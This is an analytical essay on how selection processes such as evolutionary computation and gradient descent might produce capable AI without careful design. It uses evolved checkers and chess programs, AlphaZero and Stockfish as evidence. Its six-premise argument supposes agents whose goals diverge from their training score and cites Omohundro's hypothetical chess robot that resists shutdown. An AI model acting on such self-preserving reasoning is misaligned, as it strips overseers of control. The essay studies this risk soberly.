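# Evolved software and chess-playing programs as a model of how AI could arise without careful design

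## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Evolutionary computation is a branch of computer science in which people produce software by imitating natural selection. A computer makes many variants of a program, scores each one on some task, and replaces the low scorers with altered copies of the high scorers. After enough rounds, the surviving programs may do the task well, even though nobody wrote them and possibly nobody understands how they work. Any such procedure is a *selection process*.

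Elmore, in *AI is found, not designed*, reports that many people ask her why anyone would program an artificial intelligence (AI) to be dangerous. The question assumes that a machine can behave harmfully only if a designer made it do so. If copying, changing and keeping programs can produce capable software without a detailed design, that assumption is wrong, and someone could create a capable system whose goals conflict with human interests without intending to. The argument for this conclusion has no single author, and some of its six steps have much better support than others.

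### The Chessiverse

*The Chessiverse*, a small chess project that H. G. Muller describes on his website, illustrates the whole procedure. It is an artificial world in which chess programs compete for survival. Muller is a Dutch physicist who has written chess programs since 1976, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Harm Geert Muller*.

Muller's programs begin as random sequences of machine instructions. A hand-written program, the environment, generates a chess position and gives the move to one of two competitors. If it outputs an illegal move, it loses and its opponent gets a point. If it captures the enemy king, it wins. Otherwise the environment carries out the move and the turn passes. The game is a draw after thirty moves without a capture or a pawn move. After a number of rounds, which he calls a season, the environment ranks the programs, erases all but the top-ranked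 ones and refills the population with offspring of the survivors. Some offspring are copies of a randomly chosen survivor with a few instructions changed at random, or with a random block of code inserted or deleted. Others come from *crossing over*, in which code from one survivor overwrites the code at the same address in another.

Muller expects that at the start practically every program will forfeit as soon as it has to move, so a program that can produce any legal move will easily score points. Its descendants will spread and the rest will die out. Once its opponents also make legal moves, a program will be able to win only by taking the king. The standard should therefore rise as the population improves, without Muller's intervention. The environment enforces the rules of chess but contains no strategy, so any strategy has to evolve through competition. This is a form of *self-play*,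 in which each program plays against copies or relatives of itself.

Muller offers the source code for anyone to compile, but he reports no results, not even a rough playing strength. The Chessiverse therefore illustrates the idea clearly but provides no evidence that it works. A ranking alone would be little help, because a program's points depend on its opponents, and the best program in a population of very weak players still ranks first.

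### Variation, inheritance and selection

Muller's world has the features biologists look for in any evolving population. *Variation* means that members differ from one another, here because the computer changes instructions at random. *Inheritance* means that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the population. *Selection* means that some members leave more offspring than others because of how they differ. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's claim that evolution will happen wherever these conditions hold. On this account, evolution doesn't require DNA. Copying a data structure in memory provides inheritance, and changing it at random provides variation.

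Inheritance is the easiest of these to overlook. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins uses clouds as an example of things that lack it. Clouds vary in shape and sometimes break up into smaller clouds, but a piece of a weasel-shaped cloud is no more likely than any other cloud to look like a weasel, so a good shape cannot build on an earlier one.

Selection needs a criterion. In engineering, this is usually a *fitness function*, an automatic score used to decide which programs to keep. Lehman and colleagues give the example of breeding a controller for a legged robot, where the score might be how far the robot walks before it falls. They compare this to horse breeders choosing parents with a purpose in mind. Muller's fitness function is the number of points a program collects in a season.

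*Open-ended evolution* has no fitness function. Programs copy themselves within limited memory and processor time, and those that keep copying themselves persist. In the artificial world that Ray built this way, parasites appeared that exploited other programs, followed by programs immune to them. Muller uses the term differently when he describes his own simulation as almost completely open-ended. He means that nobody knows a perfect way to play chess, so there is always room to improve. The Chessiverse is not open-ended in the first sense, because it scores its programs and breeds from the highest-ranked.

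The distinction between evolution with a fitness function and open-ended evolution matters a good deal for safety. Someone who writes a fitness function wants the programs to do something, so one can ask whether the evolved program does it. In open-ended evolution nobody has specified a task, and selection favours only persistence.

### Why selection differs from chance

Most random changes to a working program do nothing useful, and many break it, so it is reasonable to doubt that any number of them could produce a chess player. Dawkins wrote a short program to answer the same doubt about living things. Its task is to produce a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including spaces. Each character can be any of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27²⁸ possible strings, or about 10⁴⁰. Dawkins estimates that the computer he was using would take about 10³⁰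 years to produce the line by typing whole strings at random.

He then changed the procedure so that the computer starts from one random string and copies it many times, with occasional random errors. It picks the copy that most resembles the target, however slight the resemblance, and breeds the next generation from that one. In three runs the program reached the target after 43, 64 and 41 generations. The first run took about half an hour in a slow programming language, and a faster language cut the time to 11 seconds. Dawkins calls this procedure *cumulative selection*, because each generation starts from the best copy in the last. He calls the first procedure, in which each attempt starts afresh, *single-step selection*.

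Both procedures use random letters, but only one keeps partial progress. When all 28 characters have to be right in the same attempt, their probabilities multiply. If a half-right string can breed, however, its offspring mostly keep the correct half, so the total work is closer to the sum of the work for each character. In a simplified version of the program, the computer guesses one position at a time and keeps each correct letter. Each position takes 27 guesses on average, so the whole phrase takes about 28 × 27 = 756.

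All of this depends on giving credit for partial success. If the exact phrase scored 1 and everything else scored 0, every early string would score 0, selection could not favor one over another, and breeding would do no better than typing at random. Muller's design partly meets this condition. A program gets points for legal moves, even pointless ones, so selection can favor programs that make them. However, the first legal move has to come from a random sequence of instructions, and Muller gives no estimate of how long that would take.

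The weasel program is also flawed as a model, as Dawkins himself points out, because the computer holds the target from the start and measures every string against it. Living things have no such distant target, and neither does an engineer who wants a program that plays better chess than he does. *War of the Weasels* defends the example as a tutorial on cumulative selection, never meant to generate true novelty, and notes that creationists have attacked it as though it were a full account of evolution. That defence is fair, but it means the example explains only why cumulative selection is fast when a suitable score exists. It does not show whether a score can lead to something that its author does not already have.

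In principle, AI could arise without careful design, because recognising a good result is often easier than producing one. The Chessiverse has to detect that a king has fallen, which doesn't require knowing how to make it fall. The Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work* gives a simpler example, in which simple rules grow patterns and the score is how long a pattern lasts before it dies out. The experiment starts from a rule under which every pattern dies at once, and changes one randomly chosen outcome of the rule at a time. It accepts a change if the pattern then lives at least as long as before, but not for ever. This process finds rules with much longer-lived patterns, even though the score contains no description of them. These are toy patterns, and they don't show how far the method goes on a hard task.

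### Turing's child machine

The person who runs a selection process can also judge the results. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing considered how to program a machine to hold a conversation as well as a human. He guessed that the machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, about sixty people would have to work for fifty years without making mistakes. He wanted a quicker way, so he suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it.

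Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, then try another and compare. He explicitly compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to the machine correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment takes the place of natural selection. Turing had already mentioned a "genetical or evolutionary search" with survival value as its criterion in a 1948 report, which Langdon excerpts in a bibliography of genetic programming. In the same extracts, Turing lists chess and chequers among the pursuits suited to a machine with a brain and no body.

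Turing hoped that his process would be faster than evolution, partly because an intelligent experimenter can judge a machine without waiting for it to outbreed its rivals. He also saw that the experimenter need not rely on random mutations, since someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. Muller's mutations are an example of *blind variation*, which means changes made without regard to whether they are likely to help. *Informed variation* uses information about what is likely to help, and it includes both an engineer's repairs and the changes a computer makes after calculating which direction of change would improve performance.

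Turing also thought that the teacher of a learning machine would often have very little idea of what was going on inside it, even if he could predict its behaviour to some extent. This description fits present-day systems rather well. Programmers ordinarily try to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment, and Turing expected this to change with learning machines. He had little evidence to draw on. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

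### Gradient descent

*Gradient descent* is the standard way to train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. The engineers first define an error, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. A computer then works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the error, and how steeply. This list of slopes is the gradient. The computer moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that most reduces the error, and repeats. Each round replaces θ with θ − η∇E(θ), where θ is the parameters, E(θ) is the error and η is the step size.

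Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist, describes this as a search through all possible settings of the network. Engineers build the search, and it finds the settings. She also claims that natural selection is "basically the same process", since both improve a design by small local steps. That seems too strong. In support she points to conditions, worked out by Oly Sourbut, under which the two procedures give the same outputs from the same inputs, but they may differ when those conditions don't hold. Evolution tests a change only by making it, whereas gradient descent computes a direction for every parameter before taking a step. Gradient descent also usually works on one network and needs no population. And it needs an error that varies smoothly with the parameters, so it would not work on Muller's machine code, where instructions can't be changed by fractions.

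Evolved chess programs and trained neural networks still share the feature Elmore most needs. People write the procedure and the scoring rule, but nobody chooses the details of the result. An argument that relies only on this feature applies to both. An argument about speed or computing resources does not transfer as easily, because blind and informed variation may differ enormously in those respects.

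### The six premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. A process that understands nothing of a task can produce software that is good at it.
2. Such a process can reach general capability, meaning competence across most of what people can do, at an affordable cost.
3. The process selects for the score, and not for what its author intended.
4. Some of its products are *agents*, that is, systems that choose actions by what they predict the actions will bring about.
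5. The fitness function does not fix what those agents pursue.
6. Capable agents with goals that arose in this way would act against human interests.

If all six are true, people could bring a dangerous agent into existence without designing one and without anybody wishing for it.

Premise 1 claims only that something can happen, so one sound example is enough to establish it, and biology arguably supplied that example long ago. Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, takes his title from a critic who in 1868 was appalled by the implication of Darwin's theory that, to make a perfect machine, "it is not requisite to know how to make it". Dennett compares this with Turing's idea that a perfect computing machine need not know what arithmetic is. Darwin's theory concerns a maker that lacks understanding, whereas Turing's idea concerns a product that lacks it. Premise 1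 requires only that the maker can lack understanding, and it leaves open whether the resulting software understands anything.

*Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* extends the point to things that people make. It raises the possibility that violins, medical cures and styles of high jumping came more from trial and error, in which people repeated what worked, than from foresight. These examples give premise 1 some support, but less than a program evolved from random code would, because the people involved understood at least some of what they were doing.

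Premise 2 is a claim about quantity, so no single success can establish it. Natural selection produced human intelligence, but it took vast numbers of organisms over an immense span of time, and anything similar could require more computation than is feasible. A person could consistently accept that evolution might build a respectable checkers player and deny that it could build anything much more general.

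Premise 3 is partly true by definition. The selection process uses only the score, so it can select for what its author wants only as far as the score measures it. Experiments are needed to show how often the score and the author's wishes differ in practice. Lehman and colleagues write that evolution often shows researchers that they asked for something far different from what they thought they were asking for. The early Chessiverse has a mild mismatch built in, because Muller wants programs that play chess well but his score at first rewards programs that merely avoid forfeiting.

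Premises 4 and 5 begin as questions about concepts. Counting the agents among evolved programs requires some agreement on what separates a program that pursues an end from one that merely has useful reflexes. Premise 5 also rests on a logical point: a finite number of tests cannot distinguish between all the programs that would pass them. For example, one program in the Chessiverse might look ahead for a way to capture the king, while another follows habits that happen to lead to the king in the positions the environment generates. If they win the same games, they get the same points and selection does not favor either, although they might behave quite differently on an unfamiliar board. The same could hold for two agents with different goals. The logic shows that such a mismatch is possible, but finding out how common it is requires observing real systems.

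Premise 6 is mainly a conceptual claim about means and ends. Its best-known illustration is Stephen Omohundro's imagined chess robot, which resists being switched off because it can't win games while it is off. As worded, the premise is also the most ambitious, because the claim is that such agents *would* act against human interests, not just that they might. Evidence about how actual systems behave can strengthen or weaken the premise, but the reasoning has to be sound first.

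Premises 3 and 5 are easy to confuse. Premise 3 concerns a gap between the author's intention and the score, while premise 5 concerns a gap between the score and the goal of the program that earns it. Even a fitness function that captured its author's intention perfectly would leave the second gap open, because a program can earn a perfect score in every test for the wrong reason. Refuting premise 3 alone would therefore not defeat the conclusion, which needs each of the other five premises but not this one. Premise 3 only adds another way for things to go wrong.

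The argument needs all five premises to be true. Someone who gives each an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all five together only about 33 percent. That figure applies only to this route to dangerous AI, and there are others, including deliberate design. The premises also hardly deserve equal confidence, since the first can be tested directly by evolving a program to play a board game and measuring how well it plays.

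## Chess and checkers programs produced by selection

Board games are a good test of premise 1, the claim that a process with no understanding of a task can produce software that is good at it. Games have clear results, and many people and programs of known strength are available as opponents. It is hard to tell how much of a program's skill came from the process and how much came from the people who set it up, and this balance varies greatly among the systems below.

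### The Elo scale

Chess players measure strength on a scale named after Arpad Elo. The scale rests on the expected score, which is the average number of points a player should take per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. If a player's rating is D points above the opponent's, the expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Two equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. With a rating lead of 400 points, 10^(−400/400) is 0.1, so E = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should score about 91 points, perhaps from 91 wins and 9 losses, or from 82 wins and 18 draws. Conversely, a match score of E implies a rating lead of D = −400 log₁₀(1/E − 1).

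After each game, a player's rating changes by C × (result − E), where E is the expected result and C is a constant, often 32. With C at 32, a player rated 1600 gains about 29 points by beating an opponent rated 2000 and loses about 3 by losing. In American chess, a rating of 2000 makes a player an expert and 2200 a master. Grandmasters are generally rated above 2500.

Ratings only compare players within the same pool, so a rating of 2050 on a checkers website is not comparable to a rating of 2050 in chess tournaments. A program's rating also depends on the computer it runs on and the time it has to choose its moves, which matters for several of the results below.

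### A checkers player evolved from random networks

Most game-playing programs have two main parts. A search works through possible moves and replies to a depth measured in *plies*, where one ply is a move by one side. An *evaluation function* then scores each position at the end of the search by how good it is. The search usually assumes that each side will choose what is best for itself. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move.

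Chellapilla and Fogel (2001), in *Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise*, wrote the rules and the search themselves and used evolution to produce the evaluation function. This function was a neural network with 5,046 adjustable numbers. Its input was 32 numbers, one for each playable square, with 1 for a player's own checker, −1 for an opposing one, 0 for an empty square and a value K for a king. The first layer grouped the squares into overlapping blocks, from three by three up to the whole board, which told the network which squares are close together. The network also received the difference between the two sides' pieces as a separate input. This line of research is best known for a player called Blondie24.

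The process began with 15 networks whose numbers were small and random. Each network produced one offspring, and every number in the offspring differed from the parent's by some random noise. The amount of noise could evolve too:

σ′ = σ · exp(τ · N(0,1))

w′ = w + σ′ · N(0,1)

Here w is one of the network's numbers, σ is the typical size of a change to it (the step size), τ is a constant of about 0.084, and N(0,1) is a new random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Networks whose changes are too large tend to have offspring that play badly, so selection acts on the step sizes as well as on the play. The variation is blind in the strict sense because the formulas contain nothing about checkers.

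The 30 networks then played each other, looking four plies ahead. Each started five games against randomly chosen opponents and received 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −2 for a loss. The 15 with the most points survived. Selection used only the point totals, without evaluating individual moves or using the result of any single game by itself. Chellapilla and Fogel compare this to playing an unfamiliar game without knowing its object and receiving only a point total after at least five games.

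The process ran for 840 generations over six months, with 150 games per generation, or 126,000 in all. The best network then played 165 games on a gaming website, with its moves entered by hand, against people who did not know they were playing a program. It mostly searched eight plies ahead. It won 94 games, drew 32 and lost 39, and its rating was about 2046, higher than 99.61 percent of the site's rated players. It did well against opponents rated below 2000 and played about evenly with those slightly above, but lost all six games against players rated 2200 or higher.

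Chellapilla and Fogel tested how much the evolved network added to the search by playing it against a program that simply counted pieces, with both searching eight plies. The comparison matters because a search that deep would make almost any evaluation function look respectable. The network won 10 games, lost 1 and drew 3, after another program had played out the unfinished games. They put its advantage at about 400 rating points, but this leaves out the draws. Counting draws as half-points, as the Elo formula requires, gives about 265.

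The network was also slower, since it had to do thousands of calculations for each position. In a further match, each program had two minutes to search, and the piece counter typically looked two plies further ahead. The network still won 8 games, lost 2 and drew 4. Chellapilla and Fogel call this a decisive defeat for the piece counter, which seems too strong for fourteen games. By their own test, equal players would produce a result at least this uneven about 11 percent of the time. The match at equal depth is better evidence that the network had evolved to assess something about positions beyond the piece count, though Chellapilla and Fogel could not say what.

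The evolved player was also far weaker than Chinook, the best checkers program of its day. Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta built Chinook with hand-chosen features, records of expert games and a database that gave the correct result of every position with up to eight pieces. Chellapilla and Fogel give its rating as 2814. Schaeffer drew the contrast himself in an HPCwire report (2000), saying that Chinook had human expertise in it from the beginning and had not learned on its own. Careful design beat evolution at checkers by a wide margin in 2001, but Premise 1 does not require evolution to produce the better player.

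### A chess program that began with borrowed values

Chess is harder than checkers because a player has about 38 legal moves in a typical position, compared with fewer than 3 in checkers, so a search to the same depth examines far more positions. Fogel, Hays and colleagues (2004), in *A Self-Learning Evolutionary Chess Program*, dealt with this difficulty partly by starting from a program that could already play.

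The researchers started with an existing chess engine that had an alpha-beta search and databases of opening moves and endgames. It gave pieces their usual values: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. It also had tables, based on open-source programs, of what each kind of piece was worth on each square. The researchers added three small neural networks, the only parts that began with random numbers. The networks took input from a player's front two rows, a player's back two rows and the centre of the board. They chose these areas because chess players know they are important.

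Fogel and colleagues ran ten trials, each with ten parents and ten offspring. Random noise changed the piece values (except the king's), the tables and the networks. Every player played ten games against randomly chosen opponents from the population, and the ten players with the best totals survived. Fifty generations took 36 hours on an ordinary computer. The evolved player did better than the original program in all ten trials, and the difference was statistically significant in six.

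The best player from the ten trials, named Blondie25, played 120 games against the commercial program Chessmaster 8000 at various strength settings and earned an estimated rating of 2437. The starting program, without the neural networks, was rated 2066 in a similar test, so the gain was 371 points. *New results on evolving strategies in chess* (Fogel and Hays, 2003) describes an earlier experiment in which evolution improved a strategy based only on piece values and square values by an estimated 284 points. This suggests that much of such a gain can come without any networks. If so, evolution was partly retuning numbers that people had not tuned well.

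The gain in rating is more trustworthy than the rating itself. Fogel and colleagues warn that Chessmaster's own labels appeared to be too high. At its strongest it was labeled above 2800, while an independent list rated it 2517. They therefore also tested Blondie25 against Pocket Fritz 2.0, which plays at about 2300 to 2350. Blondie25 won nine games, lost two and drew one, a performance rating of about 2550. The claim that it played above master level is based on this result. But Pocket Fritz was running on a 206 MHz handheld computer, while Blondie25 had a much faster desktop machine, and twelve games is a very small sample. The match shows that the engine, databases, hardware and evolved numbers together could beat a master-level opponent, but not how much the evolved numbers contributed.

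Fogel, Hays and colleagues (2005) later continued the run to 7,462 generations. The new version won 13 of 16 games against Pocket Fritz and drew the other 3, for a performance rating of about 2650. It was significantly better than the version from generation 50, but about 150 times as many generations had added only around 100 points on this rough measure.

### Learning from grandmasters, then from each other

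In *Genetic Algorithms for Evolving Computer Chess Programs*, David, van den Herik and colleagues (2014) calculated how long it would take to evolve chess programs, too, by starting from random numbers and letting the programs play each other until they improve. With 100 programs, ten seconds per game and every program playing every other, a generation needs 4,950 games and takes 825 minutes, so a hundred generations would take about 57 days. They knew of no successful attempt to evolve a chess program's parameters this way from random values.

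They solved this by scoring programs in the early stages with a method far faster than playing games. The evaluation function had 35 parameters, such as the value of a rook, the penalty for doubled pawns and the bonus for a rook on an open file. They fixed the pawn's value at 100 as the unit and set the other 34 parameters at random. They then took 5,000 positions from the games of grandmasters rated above 2600. Each program looked one ply ahead in each position and chose a move, and its fitness was the square of the number of times it picked the grandmaster's move. Scoring a program on a thousand positions took about a second.

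The population was 100 programs, and the process ran for 200 generations, which took about two hours. In the first generation, the average program matched the grandmaster in about 800 of the 5,000 positions. The best program at the end matched in 1,620, or 32.4 percent. On another 5,000 positions not used in the evolution, it matched in 30.4 percent. The small drop suggests that the program had learned something about chess positions in general rather than merely fitting the training set.

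David and colleagues ran this stage ten times and got ten programs of similar strength but different style. These became the starting population for *coevolution*, in which a program's fitness depends on its results against the others. Each pair played four games per generation for 50 generations. The final program scored 60 percent against a version that had not gone through coevolution, a gain of about 70 points. Self-play therefore produced a fairly modest improvement beyond what the grandmasters' moves had provided.

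The search also needed tuning. Strong chess programs search some lines more deeply than others, and David and colleagues used 18 parameters to control which lines to cut short and which to extend. They scored each setting on 879 tactical positions with known best moves. The score was the total number of positions the program examined before finding the answers, with a limit of 500,000 for each problem. This gave more information than counting correct answers because it also reflected how soon the program found them. A population of ten evolved for 50 generations.

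The finished program beat Crafty, a descendant of a two-time world champion program, by 181.5 to 118.5 in 300 five-minute games, a lead of about 74 Elo points. It scored 54 percent against the commercial program Fritz, 60.2 percent against Hiarcs and 44.5 percent against Junior. One-hour games gave similar results. The match results are more informative than the program's good score on the tactical positions because, as David and colleagues point out, it had evolved to solve those positions.

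This is a strong result, but the program started with more chess knowledge than "random initialization" may suggest. People had chosen which features it would evaluate, such as doubled pawns and rooks on open files, and had decided which were bonuses and which were penalties. Evolution set how much each feature counted. The program also descended from Falcon, an established tournament program.

Some of its decisions were nevertheless surprising. With a pawn set at 100, the average evolved values were 521 for a knight, 572 for a bishop, 824 for a rook and 1,710 for a queen. Pawns were worth only a little over half as much as usual relative to the other pieces, and the finished program often sacrificed them for a better position. David and colleagues think it got this from grandmasters, who do the same. If so, the process had extracted a feature of expert play that chess programmers had mostly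 not written into their programs.

### How AlphaZero trained

AlphaZero, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, did without both the human games and the list of chess ideas. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single neural network that takes a position and produces two outputs. One is a list p of probabilities for the possible moves, and the other is a number v that forecasts the result, with −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win. The network's parameters are all random at the start, so both outputs are worthless. Training then repeats the following steps.

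1. From the current position, the program runs 800 simulated continuations. Each simulation follows moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good forecasts so far, or that earlier simulations have rarely tried.
2. The program counts how often the simulations chose each move. These counts, converted to probabilities, form a list π. The program picks its move from π, and then does the same for the other side.
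3. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is −1, 0 or 1.
4. Gradient descent changes the parameters θ to reduce the error l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².
5. The changed network plays the next games.

The first term of the error is large when the network's forecast was wrong. The second is large when the network gave a low probability to moves that the simulations favoured. The last term discourages very large parameters. The network can begin to improve because some simulations reach the end of a game, where the rules give the true result. This improves the forecasts for positions close to the end, which then improves the search in positions a little earlier. The search's results are usually better than the network's first guesses, so the network's guesses improve as it learns to predict those results, and the next search starts from the improved guesses.

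AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and 44 million games, and used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate the games. By the researchers' measurements, it overtook Stockfish, the leading open-source chess program, after four hours. During training it played all twelve of the most popular human openings, though it had never seen a human game.

AlphaZero was trained by continually updating one network. This is not selection in the strict sense, because there was no population and no step that kept the best of several variants. Its predecessor for Go, AlphaGo Zero, did have a selection step, in which a new version replaced the best earlier version only if it won at least 55 percent of the games between them. Silver and colleagues removed this step for AlphaZero. AlphaZero therefore supports premise 1 through gradient descent, which is informed variation, and provides little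 evidence about what blind variation could do in chess.

David and colleagues had argued that gradient methods would do poorly in chess because the parameters of a good evaluation function depend on one another. For example, raising three of them may make a program worse unless a fourth is raised too. This was a reasonable worry about a few dozen hand-named parameters, but it did not apply to a large neural network with millions of games to learn from. Silver and colleagues mention an exception among older designs, Meep, which had hand-made features, started from random weights, learned by self-play, and beat international masters in 13 of 15 games.

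### The match against Stockfish

In DeepMind's 2017 match against Stockfish, played over 100 games at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, as Chess.com reported in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*. That score corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points.

The conditions of AlphaZero's match against Stockfish were controversial. Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess* collected reactions from leading players and published a statement by Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers. Romstad objected that the fixed minute per move disabled Stockfish's code for choosing when to use extra time. He added that the version was a year old, ran with more parallel threads than anyone had properly tested, and had too little memory for storing positions. He thought there would have been many more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura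 complained that AlphaZero was in effect using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like his laptop.

DeepMind reran the match, and *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver et al., 2018) reports 1,000 games at three hours per side plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish now had 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess championship. *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* (2018), by the chess journalist Albert Silver, adds that Stockfish's memory for positions rose from 1 gigabyte in the 2017 paper to 32 gigabytes, and that Stockfish had access to endgame tables. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. It also won matches against a newer Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book, and it still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time.

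The results partly supported both sides of the dispute. The share of draws rose from 72 to about 84 percent, as Romstad had expected. AlphaZero's score of 57.45 percent implies a lead of about 52 Elo points, roughly half its lead in the first match. Albert Silver gives 104 points for the rerun, but the published wins and losses don't support that figure. AlphaZero still won under the better conditions, with 155 wins to 6, a margin far too large to be luck.

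The hardware complaint is harder to settle. AlphaZero played its matches on four specialised chips, and Silver and colleagues compare each of these to a high-end graphics card, so "supercomputer" is an exaggeration. Stockfish can't use such chips, so no machine would have been neutral. Stockfish also examined about 60 million positions per second, compared with AlphaZero's 60,000. But Romstad seems right that the "4 hours of learning" was highly misleading, since the training used thousands of chips. The exact margin hardly matters for premise 1, because a program that began with random play had become at least as strong as the best program that decades of chess programming had produced.

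### How Stockfish chooses its changes

The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat had an evaluation function full of human chess knowledge, including piece values, pawn structure and king safety. Silver and colleagues report that its weights were tuned both manually and automatically. Its developers also use a public testing system called Fishtest, which is a kind of selection process. Anyone can propose a change to the program, often just a different number or an extra condition in the search. Fishtest then plays the changed program against the current one on volunteers' computers. Developers judge the change by its results in these games, without requiring anyone to show that it makes sense as chess.

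The system needs so many games because useful changes are usually tiny. A program that is 2 Elo points stronger has an expected score of about 0.5029. If half of all games are draws, the score of a single game has a standard deviation of about 0.35. An edge of 0.0029 would then reach twice its standard error after about 60,000 games.

Fishtest reduces this number with a sequential probability ratio test, which looks at the results as they come in and stops when they are clear enough. The developers choose two hypotheses, for instance that the change is worth nothing and that it is worth 2 points. The system then tracks

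LLR = ln [ P(results, if worth 2 points) / P(results, if worth nothing) ].

If the developers accept a 5 percent risk of error in each direction, the change passes when this number reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, and fails when it falls to −2.94. A bad change may fail within a few thousand games, while a borderline one can take many times more. A change that passes in fast games usually has to pass again in slower ones. Developers can also propose removing code, and the removal passes if the program seems to lose no meaningful strength.

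The programmers use what they know to propose variations, but many of them fail anyway. The test then selects among them as Turing's experimenter would, except that the reason a change works plays no part in the selection. Over the years, this process has filtered a huge number of small ideas, producing a search algorithm that no single person designed as a whole.

The evaluation function has since changed more radically. In 2017 Silver and colleagues wrote that alpha-beta programs with neural networks had been unable to compete with faster hand-made evaluation functions. In 2020 Stockfish adopted a neural network that can be updated with little computation after each move, and its developers later removed the hand-written evaluation altogether. The strongest engines of the mid-2020s have been Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's approach, using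 self-play games from volunteers' computers. Stockfish's developers train its network by gradient descent, largely on positions from Leela's games. People still write the search in both engines, but the evaluation function is now learned through training.

### What people supplied and what the process found

| System | What people supplied | What the process found | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chellapilla and Fogel's checkers player | Rules, search, network layout, piece count | 5,046 network numbers and the value of a king | About 2046 on a checkers website |
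| Fogel and colleagues' chess program of 2004 | Rules, search, opening and endgame databases, standard piece and square values, network layout | Better piece and square values, and the numbers in three small networks | 371 points above its starting point; about 2550 in 12 games against Pocket Fritz |
| David and colleagues' chess program | Rules, search methods, a list of 35 evaluation parameters, grandmaster moves, solved tactical problems | 34 evaluation values and 18 search settings | 60.5 percent against Crafty; 44.5 percent against Junior |
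| AlphaZero | Rules, general search method, network layout, limit on game length | All the network's parameters | 57.45 percent against Stockfish in 1,000 games |
| Stockfish, mid-2020s | Rules, search, proposed changes, network layout | Which changes help, and the network's parameters | Among the strongest engines in existence |

In every row, people wrote the rules and a search method, and in some they supplied much more. The claim that no design was needed is therefore false if it means that people designed nothing. Sipper, Azaria and colleagues acknowledge this in *Designing an Evolutionary Strategizing Machine for Game Playing and Beyond*, where they write that their evolved players for backgammon, chess endgames and simulated tank fights became competitive with humans "after having imbued the evolutionary process with human intelligence". The Chessiverse would be a purer test, but it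 has no reported results.

The search, which the experimenters supplied, is an especially large advantage. According to Chellapilla and Fogel, a checkers program that looks eight plies ahead and only counts pieces will beat many people. One could therefore argue that these experiments start with a competent player and use evolution to refine it.

The reply is that nobody wrote the playing knowledge itself. Chellapilla and Fogel didn't know what their network had learned, so they can't have put it there. No programmer told AlphaZero which openings to play. This reply is good, but it applies less well to systems where people had to be able to play well to supply their part. Writing David and colleagues' list of parameters took a lot of chess knowledge, and the grandmasters whose moves served as the score obviously had it too. In that experiment the process recovered and weighed knowledge that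 humans already had. Much the same is true of the piece and square values that Fogel and colleagues started with.

AlphaZero passes this check almost completely. Its designers needed the rules and great skill in machine learning, but they didn't need to know that controlling the centre is useful or that a queen is worth more than a rook. The same method and network architecture also learned shogi and Go, so the designed part can't have contained much that was specific to chess. The checkers player comes fairly close. Its designers gave it the piece count, and the best networks in the first generation relied on it, but their later improvement came from random changes and selection by point totals.

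Premise 1 therefore seems true, at least for board games, in the sense the argument requires. People who don't know how to do a task well can build a process that produces a program better at it than they are. The evidence is very strong for informed variation, since AlphaZero played better than any human, but much weaker for blind variation starting from random numbers. The best example of the latter is a checkers player one class below master, which took six months to evolve and lost every game against its strongest human opponents.

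## What blind selection costs, and what makes it cheaper

Evolving one checkers player took six months, which is discouraging for premise 2, the claim that a selection process can reach general capability with a practical amount of time and computation. One of the earliest attempts to get a computer to program itself had already run into the difficulty with blind variation.

### Friedberg's machine

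In 1958 Friedberg proposed that a computer could learn a task without precise instructions by trying many programs and tracking which instructions went with success. He tested the idea on an IBM 704, where, according to The Harvard Crimson, he simulated a computer called Herman, which had a 64-instruction program, along with a "Teacher" and a "Learner". The Teacher checked whether the program gave the right answer. The Learner recorded which instruction had most often been in each of the 64 places when the program succeeded, and favoured that instruction in later trials.

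The tasks were tiny. In one, Herman had to read two binary digits and output 1 only if both were 1. Friedberg reported limited success. *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959) was more critical of the technique, reporting that the machine made several hundred thousand errors before its first success and that a task combining two such tasks would take several hundred thousand times as long.

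Marvin Minsky pointed out in his 1961 survey, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, that Herman had taken about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. After several improvements, and with some useful instructions added by hand, it did only a little worse than chance. Minsky suspected that the improvements had helped only by making the search more random.

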